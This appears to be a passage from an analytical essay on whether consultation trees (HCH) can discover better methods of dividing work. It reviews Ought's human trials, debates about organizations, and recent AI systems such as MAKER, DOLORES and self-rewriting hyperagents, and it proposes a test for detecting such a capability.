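At the end of that year, Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, about 50 hours of work in all. The participants came from OpenAI, MIRI (Yudkowsky's research institute) and similar organizations, and Stuhlmüller acknowledged that they already knew what amplification was for. In six of the sessions they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. They worked in Mosaic, a web app that supported sub-questions, time budgets and pointers. It showed each person one workspace at a time, usually for 90 seconds.

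The participants solved only a few of the questions they tried. One person needs 5 to 10 minutes for such a question, but Ought found that a group needs at least one to two hours, longer than a session. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much participants could read and write in each workspace, for example to 400 characters. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and more time. The approach seemed to Ought neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

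The participants looked for better methods. They built up a document of strategies over several sessions and proposed norms, for example on whether to return time that a sub-question didn't need. But they were not yet following these norms consistently, and Ought didn't report whether any strategy improved the results. They also developed their ideas in a group chat, where everyone could discuss the whole exercise and remember earlier sessions. Members of a consultation tree have no such chat, so even a very good strategy developed there would be weak evidence that a tree could have found one.

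Ought had more success with reuse in a separate program called Affable, which records what a person does and repeats it. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any program. After he worked through two short expressions, Affable could evaluate every other expression without further help. Two examples are strikingly few, but Elkins already knew the method. Nobody in this debate disputes that trees are computationally universal, which is what the result confirms.

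### Ten-minute turns at a programming problem

Ought also tried a looser arrangement called Relay, in which participants took turns at mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next. Nobody had to split the problem into sub-questions, because Ought wanted to see what people would come up with themselves. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four of them.

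The 36 unsolved problems are weak evidence about whether the work can be divided, because the average problem got only seven turns, or about 70 minutes. By comparison, the programmer who proposed the relay game gave himself a 75% chance of solving one Project Euler puzzle alone in five hours. The puzzle is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes, counting the original. Ought also pointed out that some participants couldn't have solved the problems by themselves, and that strangers sometimes introduced bugs that later players inherited.

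One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading it took the whole ten minutes, which is what Zhu feared would happen to scientists with ten minutes each. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a definite task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which they could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

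While working, several players found ways to divide and check the work. They learned to use part of their turn to prepare the next one by restating the problem more simply, writing tests for finished parts, and keeping a list that separated tasks ready to start from tasks that were still too vague. However, players usually needed several attempts to get a feel for working this way, so the learning depended on people coming back. Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

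People can divide programming successfully when they have a suitable scheme, but inventing such a scheme is much harder than using one. Aghayi and LaToza, at George Mason University, studied microtask programming, in which developers complete many small separate jobs, and found no significant difference in code quality.

### A game that was supposed to produce strategies

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to divide tasks to asking them to divide the checking of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that even moderately interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees of subtasks, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. By that autumn, according to Ought, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week.

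In the new game, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters of the critic's much longer review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer and the other gave a plausible wrong one, and the judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, the experts again gave two answers, and a new judge had to choose between them. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

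Ought expected that with clear rules and feedback, good strategies would emerge as more people tried to win. This came close to testing the proposed sign directly, and the result was negative. Participants found some interesting tactics, but many of these worked only for this game or for music reviews. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would need to concentrate on the problem for longer.

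One strategy, a pure meta-question from Christiano and Saunders, had the judge always ask the experts what procedure to use for deciding between the answers, and then follow it. Other strategies had the experts state probabilities, split their answers into separate claims, or write out a complete argument in advance. Ought thought all of these contained promising ideas but that none was enough by itself.

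The participants had little chance to learn which strategies worked. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without answering its top-level question. Until a tree finishes, nobody knows whether its strategy picked the honest expert. Ought shortened the game by having the experts agree to explore only one path through the tree, and decided that its own employees would design the strategies from then on. This was sensible for the research, but strategies designed by employees don't count as methods the tree discovered.

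### Judging arguments about films

The last large trial tested only judgement. Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. An argument passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgements, and at least four people judged each step in the 49 arguments it analysed fully.

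| What the argument contained | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 28 of 51 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claim and quotations | 33 of 51 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 34 of 49 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Evidence seems to have helped, but the extra level of smaller claims made hardly any difference. The figures are also biased upwards, because Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data. With three other settings, the longest arguments led to correct verdicts between 55% and 67% of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones.

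Some of the mistakes came from cutting up the text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quoted passages, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant adults who behaved immaturely. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, since one character was a college graduate, but no 200-character quotation made it clear. Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that essential evidence was missing, which is hard to spot in a small piece of an argument.

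Experts had decided how to divide every argument, so the trial couldn't show whether judges would find better ways to divide them. It does suggest that untrained people would often misjudge a proposed method, even in an argument with five or fewer steps.

### What happened to the forecasts

Ought next wanted to show that five levels worked better than two, but it had already finished these trials at the end of 2019. It went on to build Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Dai found the results not very conclusive and asked whether they were the last, and what that implied for the whole approach.

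Ought had always intended to replace its participants with machines. In 2019, it had a system that used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to split questions into parts, look them up on Google and combine the results. The system answered about 30% of a set of complex questions correctly. Elicit later became a research assistant that finds and summarizes papers. In 2022, Ought released its primer on factored cognition, along with software for dividing work among calls to a language model. One of Ought's founders described Elicit as a bet that dividing tasks into steps people can understand could compete with training a model on results alone. The trials with people, however, ended before they had answered the main question.

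In 2018 Christiano forecast good demonstrations within one or two years, and he was wrong. He expected that either a machine would do much of the work, which would have to wait for better models, or people would leave parts of the reasoning as stubs and fill in the details only where somebody challenged them. When a reader asked after two years whether such demonstrations had appeared, he answered "I think not." He said he had changed his mind mostly about people, institutions and getting things done. He also invited readers to check again a year later, and said that a lack of clear progress by then on physics questions, which he thought were considerably easier than Hessian-free optimization, should count as further evidence against him. Ought's list of tools and reports, which runs to September 2022, includes nothing that would count as a good demonstration.

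Harth correctly predicted, with 85% confidence, that Ought would not demonstrate something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with members who didn't know the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. He wrote that he would have said 50% to 60% before working on his sequence. But he made the forecast after reading Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report, when Ought had already ended its trials. If nobody attempts a demonstration, none will appear whether or not Harth is right about HCH, so his correct forecast is almost no evidence for his theory. Christiano's incorrect forecast is slightly more informative, since people did spend at least part of those two years trying.

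### Companies and other groups

Wentworth sees no need to wait for special experiments, because many groups already try to divide hard problems. This evidence is easy to get, there is a huge amount of it, and in his view it shows that people are generally bad at dividing problems. He accepts that some work divides well, such as production on an assembly line, and he is more hopeful about mathematics. But a tree that has to divide everything, including the problem of making AI safe, can fail because of a single part that nobody can divide. A group of 100 can always match one person by letting that person do all the work, so a real test must give everyone only small jobs.

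Dai objected that a company's employees want different things and its coordinators are expensive, while the members of HCH are copies of one person and cost nothing. Dai pointed out that economists explain most of the waste in organizations by conflicts of interest. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of their explanations for why large firms exist would no longer apply.

Wentworth answered from his experience at startups of about 20 people, who mostly shared the same aims but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He put much of this down to credit assignment, or finding out whose work caused a success or a failure. Another commenter described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million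 chance of catching the virus, and nearly all the negotiating stopped. Their trouble had come from lacking a quick way to tell one another how much a risk mattered, not from cheating.

Dai replied that gathering such information is merely slow and expensive, and that HCH has unlimited free labour. This seems right for HCH, but much less so for any tree people could build. Another participant suggested that a tree could use 90% or even 99% of its effort to improve its own organization, which no company could afford. Wentworth thought that this work would be about as hard as making AI safe, and that the tree would have to do both.

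Using copies of one person also wouldn't remove Christiano's worry about messages that spread only because they are good at spreading. Wentworth imagined a member far down the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. In a huge tree, the messages like this that reach the top could be the most persuasive of an enormous number, even though everyone means well.

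Ought's trials give Wentworth some support. People in the Mosaic and Relay sessions were on the same side, yet they had trouble with schedules, norms and notes, so conflicting incentives can't be the whole explanation. But they were not copies of one person. Some Relay players were far better programmers than others, and strangers had no reason to trust each other's code. No trial has separated these causes, and doing so with people would be hard.

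### What a small trial can say about a huge tree

Shah told Harth that, in his view, amplification could work even if people could never solve a textbook's hardest exercise in this way. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve one without extra tricks, such as storing and reusing work or having machines divide it, and he doubted that Ought expected it either. He thought Ought had chosen tasks where success would help build a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would show that the approach couldn't work.

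Ought's trials were far smaller than Shah's tree, which has 100 levels. At ten minutes per member, 150 hours of work a week covers 900 members. If each member consults two others, Ought's participants would need about 36 weeks to fill a tree with 15 levels, and another 36 to fill the sixteenth level.

In late 2018 Ought added "oracles" to Mosaic, people with full background knowledge and no time limit who answer some of the sub-questions directly. Oracles make it possible to test one level of a large tree without building the rest. If a member gets perfect replies and still can't solve the problem, adding any number of people to answer the same sub-questions wouldn't help. A trial like this could therefore produce the informative failures that Shah found missing, and would test Harth's ceiling fairly directly.

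Using oracles could also make the result too favourable, because an oracle might answer the one sub-question that no tree could have divided. Ought tried to avoid this by giving the oracles only sub-questions that clearly could be divided. Meta-questions, such as which sub-questions to ask, are harder to handle. A member who fails may just have asked the wrong sub-questions, and in a full tree they could have asked for help finding better ones. If the oracles give that help, they supply the method themselves, and the trial can't show whether the tree would have found it.

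## What AI systems that revise their own methods have shown

Ought's participants could fill about 900 ten-minute workspaces in a week. A program can now ask language models more than a million questions in a single run, so building a large tree is no longer the main difficulty. For the proposed sign, who supplies the methods matters more. In some systems, people write the method and the models only carry it out. Other systems choose how to split each task, learn to divide work through training, or rewrite their own code.

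### A million steps with a method supplied in advance

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

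Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate agent, which here means a single call to a language model. Their system, MAKER, repeats these steps:

1. An agent receives the previous move, the position of the disks and a strategy. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.
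2. The agent replies with one move and the position that results.
3. The program throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format.
4. The program puts the same question to more agents until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes to the next agent.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

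1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99.9%, a system without voting would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵⁵ of making all the moves correctly. Requiring a lead of two votes raises this to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that was far from the best in 2025. The system did not change during the run. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, and the sampled wrong answers had all read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, giving disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. The right answer still won, but if most agents had made this mistake, voting would have selected the wrong answer.

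MAKER is good evidence that a tree can be much more reliable than its members, but almost none that a tree can find methods, because every agent's instructions included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues chose this design to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one, and they treated how to find good ways to split a task automatically as an open question. Each agent also worked much like one of Zhu's human transistors, although the task as a whole was easy to understand.

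Meyerson and colleagues also ran a smaller trial in which the agents chose the splits. Several agents proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems, each with a rule for combining the answers. Other agents voted on the proposals, and the system then split the simpler problems in the same way, down to a fixed depth. Accuracy rose as the researchers required more votes, reaching 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers. But the system started afresh with each problem, so it could not have reused even a split as good as Karatsuba's.

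### Systems that choose a split for each task

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it often does worse as the text gets longer. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a system that keeps a long text outside the model, as a variable in a Python program. The model writes code to look at parts of the text and split it up, and can make new model calls to answer questions about the pieces. The variable serves the same function as a pointer in Ought's taxonomy.

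In the original system, these trees had only one level of helpers by default, and the helpers couldn't split their questions further, according to *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduced the main experiments with other models. Plain models were already nearly perfect at finding a single fact in a long text, so the system helped mainly with questions that required combining information from many places. The reproduction also found that models could overthink and make redundant calls, which used huge numbers of tokens and sometimes ruined the format of the answer.

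Later work trained models to use this kind of recursion. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models in which each call opens a fresh context for a sub-problem and returns only the answer, which is close to weak HCH.

DOLORES, a system from the University of Washington, decides how to split a task while working on it. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) illustrates this with the question of which volleyball court in the "City by the Bay" has hosted the most matches that went to a tie-break. The system goes through these steps:

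1. The model at the top writes a short piece of code that asks a language model which city the nickname means.
2. The program runs the code and shows the model the answer, San Francisco.
3. The model writes more code, which calls a new copy of DOLORES to list the courts. Further copies find the scores for each court and count the tie-breaks.
4. Ordinary code picks the court with the highest count.

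Because the model gets each result before it writes the next piece of code, it can alternate between asking and answering, as Harth thought good thinking requires. For one test question, the systems had to find a friend of the daughter-in-law of a person with a certain date of birth. A rival system found the person but stopped because the article listed no daughter-in-law. DOLORES looked up the person's son, then the son's wife, then her friend.

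The researchers compared DOLORES with four other scaffolds, which are programs that organize calls to a language model. They tested three models on four sets of questions, and DOLORES came first in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. On average it scored 24.8% higher than the best rival, but this is a relative gain, and many of the scores were low. On questions about very long transcripts of role-playing games, for example, DOLORES scored 0.132 out of 1 with a mid-sized model, and the best rival scored 0.077.

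DOLORES also used 12.9 times as many tokens on average. To make token use about equal, the researchers ran the best rival several times on each question and took its most common answer. They also tested DOLORES without the worked examples in its instructions. The table gives the scores with the mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B.

| Questions | Best rival, one run | Best rival, equal tokens | DOLORES | DOLORES without examples |
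|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts spread over several documents | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Relationships in an invented world | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Research on the web | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Long game transcripts | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

DOLORES's advantage on the first set nearly disappears at equal cost. Its advantage on web research is also uncertain, because the same rival had scored 0.23 in the main experiment. On the other two sets the advantage is large, and extra runs didn't help the rival, so the way DOLORES divided the work seems to have mattered there, not just the amount of computing.

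However, much of that skill came from people. For each set of questions, the researchers made up two or three similar tasks, wrote down how they would solve them, and turned their reasoning into five to ten worked examples. Without the examples, scores fell by about 70% on average. When the researchers replaced the examples with a written explanation of how to divide tasks, scores were even lower than with no examples. They concluded that current models still need people to work out how to divide tasks, and that DOLORES can't handle a new field where tasks must be divided very differently unless somebody writes examples for it. The examples don't count towards the proposed sign because people outside the tree wrote them. The models in this test were also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might need fewer examples.

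Models may know useful methods that they don't use without help. Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, analysed about 192,000 records of reasoning from 18 models. On open-ended problems, the models tended to use rigid step-by-step reasoning, although more varied approaches succeeded more often. The researchers then told models which kinds of thinking to use and in what order, based on earlier successes. For a diagnosis, a model might be told to choose a strategy, then think about the concepts involved, then look for causes. This guidance improved performance by up to 66.7% on complex problems. A definite plan for one type of problem is much easier to follow than general advice about dividing tasks, which may explain why this guidance helped when the written explanation in DOLORES failed.

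The setup around a model still matters for the strongest systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted by Mowshowitz in November 2026). Someone who saw only the first score might have attributed the missing 30% to a limit of the model. However, people apparently adapted the setup, rather than the model doing so during the test, so the comparison shows how much a better method can improve results but doesn't show that a system can find one.

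### Coordinators that learn to delegate

Researchers can train a coordinator, a model that divides the work among helpers, instead of writing examples. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Puppeteer, from Tsinghua University, was the earliest system in its collection to train the coordinator itself. Puppeteer's coordinator learns which helper should take the next turn, and its reward depends only on the team's final result. The survey notes that the helpers' abilities limit what the team can gain, because the helpers don't change.

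The coordinator in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) makes more of the plan itself. The Conductor is a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, that learned to divide problems, write instructions for stronger models and decide which of them should see each other's work. It achieved the best results of its time on several difficult tests, beating arrangements that people had designed. With further training, it could also hand part of a problem to another copy of itself.

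The main difficulty in training a coordinator is credit assignment, which also troubled Wentworth's startups. If a coordinator asks ten sub-questions and the final answer is wrong, a single score for the whole attempt doesn't show which question was the bad one. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes a way to get more information out of each attempt:

1. The coordinator sets some intermediate goals and plans which jobs depend on which others.
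2. It gives the jobs to helpers and tools, looks at the results, and plans again.
3. During training, the program goes back to points where the coordinator made a decision and tries alternatives from there.
4. It scores each alternative by how well the task went, how much the work cost, and whether the plan was complete enough to carry out.
5. Training then changes only the coordinator, while the helpers stay as they were.

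For example, one plan might lead to a correct answer in three of four attempts, while another plan from the same point does so in one of four. Everything before that point was the same, so the difference probably comes from the plan. This tests ways of dividing work directly, but each comparison requires finishing the task several more times.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026) adds feedback from the helpers to the final result as a training signal. Its coordinator gives each helper a goal, selected background information, some tools and a budget, much as a member does in Ought's scheme. A helper who lacked a document is well placed to report it, while the final score might never reveal the problem. Such feedback partly answers Dai's question about how a tree could trace a bad answer to its cause.

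Training seems to produce coordinators that divide work better than they did at first. But researchers, not the coordinator, designed the training and chose the reward. The improvement is also stored inside a model, where nobody can read it or check it as a method. *AOrchestra* (2026) offers an alternative that leaves the coordinator's model unchanged. Another model reviews records of the coordinator's work and suggests edits to its written instructions, the coordinator tries the new instructions, and the cycle repeats. People can read the resulting instructions, which are closer to a manual that a consultation tree writes for itself.

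### Programs that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, starts with one coding agent, which is a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent's own program is also software, so it can edit that too. The system keeps every working version in an archive and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a version from the archive, favouring high scores and versions with few descendants.
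2. A language model reads that version's code and the record of a task it attempted, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The chosen version edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give a formula for a very similar way of picking versions in step 1. If a version has score α and n working descendants, its weight is

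1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where m is the average of the three best scores so far. If m is 0.4, a version that scores 0.5 and has three descendants gets a weight of about 0.18. One that scores only 0.3 but has no descendants gets about 0.27, so the system will choose it more often. This is useful because the best versions often descend from ones that looked unpromising.

After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score had risen from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 programming tasks it practised on, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, most of which it had not seen. The language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from changes to the program around it.

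The system is limited because people wrote the instructions for proposing improvements in step 2 and it can't change them. Its method also relies on the agent getting better at editing itself as it gets better at its task. That happens when the task is programming, but it might not when the task is judging research papers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this limit with hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single program that can rewrite both of its parts, the one that does tasks and the one that proposes and makes changes. The initial instruction for making changes is little more than to modify any part of the code. The hyperagent can change its instructions, tools, memory, and the number and order of its calls to the language model. It can't change the model, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the way the system picks versions from the archive.

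On the programming tasks, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, going from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. The researchers also ran them for 100 rounds on two other jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing a reward function, which scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour so that the robot can learn a movement. The table gives the median test scores from five runs.

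| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed procedure for making changes | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each job | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review exaggerates the improvement, because the starting program scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong format. A version that accepted almost every paper scored 0.49, so it is more useful to measure the improvement from about 0.5. The differences between hyperagents and the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine were not statistically significant, but no one had adapted the hyperagents to the jobs.

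The robot results show that some of the skill carried over to a different task. The hyperagents practised by teaching the robot to walk, and were then tested on getting its body as high off the ground as possible. They almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often only made it stand tall.

Zhang and colleagues counted rounds, not the amount of computing. Later versions could make more calls to the language model in each round, within a time limit, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computing.

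### Whether the new methods included splitting and checking

AI systems that revise their own methods have found better ways of dividing work, though on a small scale. In one run on paper review, version 39 of the system told the model to act as a rigorous and critical reviewer, which proved unreliable. By version 54 the system had recorded the lesson "for LLMs, use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It then split each review into two stages, first finding weaknesses with a checklist and then deciding by fixed rules. Nobody had given the system this division, which can be reused for other tasks of the same kind.

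The hyperagents also learned to check their own results. They wrote code that recorded each version's scores and warned when nearly all the predictions were the same. In one case the system detected that it was accepting 99% of papers, and after it corrected this, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. Another time it recorded that one version was accurate but too harsh, that a later one was more balanced, and that the change after that made the reviews much too lenient. It used these notes to plan the next version.

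The hyperagents' notes included a diagnosis and a plan, unlike the ten pages of notes that one player inherited in Ought's Relay game. But each hyperagent could look at the whole program and all the earlier results, which a member of a consultation tree can't do.

The best evidence about checking comes from a grading task. Zhang and colleagues had hyperagents grade solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, using grades from human experts as the standard. In one run that started with a human-designed grader, accuracy on the full set of solutions rose from 56.1% to 60.1% after 200 rounds. The original grader tended to call a solution either completely right or completely wrong, and it recognized 13 of the nearly correct solutions. The new one recognized 43, but it was a little worse at recognizing fully correct solutions.

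It is less clear whether any of these methods were new to the language model. Checklists, score records and notes are common ideas that would have appeared many times in its training data. When the researchers let hyperagents change how the system picked versions from the archive, all five runs independently arrived at variants of the upper confidence bound rule, a textbook formula that gives extra weight to options that have been tried less often. Because every run reached the same known formula, it seems more likely that the model recalled it than discovered it. The system did work out for itself when the formula would be useful, which is part of choosing a method, but this is much easier than what Karatsuba did.

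### Whether later improvements came more easily

Zhang and colleagues tested whether experience helps a system find further improvements. They took hyperagents that had practised on paper review and robot training and had them grade Olympiad solutions, which was a new task. The researchers held the procedure for making changes fixed and allowed 50 rounds of changes to the part that did the grading.

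| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The part that does tasks | 0.10 |
| The part that makes changes | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The hyperagents had learned something about improving programs that was useful on a job they had never seen. This result is the closest any of these systems has come to the proposed sign. Nearly all the benefit came from the part of the hyperagents that makes changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed no such benefit, even in the version that people had adapted to the earlier jobs.

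The size of the effect is partly due to the starting score. The untrained program again scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and without any experience the system usually failed to fix this in 50 rounds. A procedure that has learned to read test results before making changes would find the problem quickly. So the experiment may mostly show that the hyperagents had learned to check what went wrong, an important lesson that a system can learn only once.

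A longer experiment supports this reading. After 200 rounds of improving their own procedures, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience gave the experienced hyperagents a head start, but the others had almost caught up by the end.

The attempt to improve the search itself was also only partly successful. The average score on paper review and robot training was 0.43 when versions were picked at random from the archive, 0.49 when hyperagents could rewrite the rule for picking them, and 0.53 with the rule designed by people. None of these differences was statistically significant, but nothing suggests that the system had become better than people at organizing its own search.

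In all these experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues think the fixed tasks and scores may be responsible, and they don't claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. The unchanging language model may also be a cause. At least one run dates from January 2026, when the best models were much weaker than at the end of the year. Finding out which of these limits mattered would require repeating the experiments with harder tasks or a better model.

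### Which steps of the proposed sign have appeared

AI systems have proposed ways to split a task, tested new procedures and reused the ones that scored better. Hyperagents did all of this within one run, and their revised methods included splitting tasks and checking work. They also found a better way of making improvements and used it on a new kind of task, which shows more than finding a single good method would.

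In every case, though, people supplied the scores used to decide which changes were better. MAKER's agents and the helpers in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* can judge or comment on parts of the work, but no system here has shown that it can reliably choose between whole methods on a task without a known answer. The systems that rewrote their methods also weren't trees of members with a narrow view, and the systems most like such trees used human-designed methods or training.

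Nobody has yet shown that such a system can find a way of dividing work that its language model didn't already know, or that it can keep finding better ones without levelling off. Those results would distinguish a tree above the threshold from one that only makes better use of what its members know.

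## How a crossing would be recognized

Taken literally, the proposed sign is too easy to show, because a stuck tree could find and use a better method once or twice by luck. A useful test has to establish whether the tree can keep finding better methods.

### A ladder of skill with methods

The table lists five things a tree might do with methods, from the easiest to the hardest, with examples from multiplication.

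| What the tree does | Example |
|---|---|
| Uses a method that people gave it | Splits every multiplication into four products, as instructed |
| Chooses among given methods | Uses four products for short numbers and Karatsuba's three for long ones |
| Invents a better method for one task | Finds Karatsuba's three products without help |
| Reuses the method on a new kind of task | Uses the same three products to multiply polynomials |
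| Improves the way it invents methods | Learns to look for one combined calculation whenever a formula needs only a total, and finds later methods sooner |

A tree that only uses given methods, as MAKER did, can be extremely reliable and still need people for every new kind of task. Choosing among given methods improves its results, but it can't do better than the best method on the list. Inventing a method is more impressive, though a stuck tree could find Karatsuba's method by testing 560 combinations. Reusing the method on a new kind of task shows that it is general, but the tree may never find another.

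The sign of a crossing should be an improvement in how the tree invents methods, because that makes further discoveries more likely. For example, a tree that had learned to look for combined calculations might also look for them when multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Volker Strassen found in 1969 that two-by-two matrices can be multiplied with seven products instead of the obvious eight.

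Even this kind of improvement can be a one-time event. The hyperagents may mostly have learned to check what had gone wrong, which a system can learn only once. A reasonable standard would require at least two such improvements in a row, each helping with tasks unlike the ones that led to it.

### Whether the sign is necessary or sufficient

A tree of unlimited size can cross the threshold without ever needing better ways of dividing work, because it can succeed by blind search. For example, the fixed table of responses in Christiano's *universality and security amplification* might just have members try longer and longer proofs.

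A tree also doesn't have to improve the way it invents methods if its original way keeps producing new ones. Toom and Cook's generalization, for example, produces a new method for every number of parts the factors are split into, although only for multiplication. A tree with a limited budget can't rely on blind search, so the sign is much closer to being necessary for such a tree. The exception would be a tree that people had given an excellent way of inventing methods at the start.

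The sign isn't sufficient either. Christiano's *capability amplification* gives an example in which a person's brain contains a random function. Someone reads them a string of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and they reply with 0 or 1. No rule connects the replies, so the only way to learn the reply to a string is to read it to them. A member who lasts one day can hear at most 86,400 digits, so no tree of such members can find the reply to a string of 86,401. The tree could keep inventing better methods for mathematics and medicine forever and still be unable to find it.

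Christiano thought the importance of such an obstruction depends on what the information is about. Nobody needs the values of a random function, but the obstruction would matter a great deal if the function stood for a kind of judgement that people can form only after months with a subject and can't put into words. Harth feared something close to this.

The sign can only be evidence of a crossing, and its strength depends on how often a stuck tree would show it too. Suppose someone thinks a tree has a 20% chance of being universal, and that a universal tree would pass a certain test 60% of the time. A pass raises the 20% to only 27% if a stuck tree would pass 40% of the time, but to 75% if a stuck tree would pass 5% of the time.

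### A test with frozen members

A test could work like this:

1. Researchers choose several families of tasks and keep some of the families hidden. Each task comes with the facts it requires.
2. They freeze the members, which means that the same models, with the same time limits, take part throughout. The members have no internet access and no outside advice.
3. The tree practises on the familiar families with a fixed budget. It checks its own work and decides which methods to keep in its store.
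4. Another copy of the tree gets the same total budget, and spends it on solving tasks with the old methods.
5. Researchers score both copies on unseen tasks from the familiar and the hidden families.
6. They remove the store of methods and score the tree again.

The tasks have to include the facts needed to solve them, because Christiano accepts that even a universal group will fail at some problems for lack of knowledge. Human members remember what they learn, so researchers can't freeze them and would have to bring in new people for each round.

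The tree can use tools and still count as doing its own checking. A proof checker is fair, because the tree could use it on any future theorem, but a list of correct answers to the practice tasks is outside help. Requiring the tree to do its own checking makes the test much harder. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues had models revise their own harness, the set of prompts, tools and control programs around a model. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 computing jobs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had only its own judgement to guide the revisions, its success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

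If removing the store makes no difference, the stored methods didn't cause the improvement. But a drop in performance doesn't prove that they did, because almost any text can change how a language model behaves. In *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights*, Mitra and Saluja (2026) gave a small model a neutral note that told it little more than to handle each request using the available functions. On unseen tool-use tasks, the model scored 4.5 percentage points higher with this note than with none, and it did worse with lessons written by larger models than with the note. Researchers should also replace the store with a neutral text and see how much of the improvement remains.

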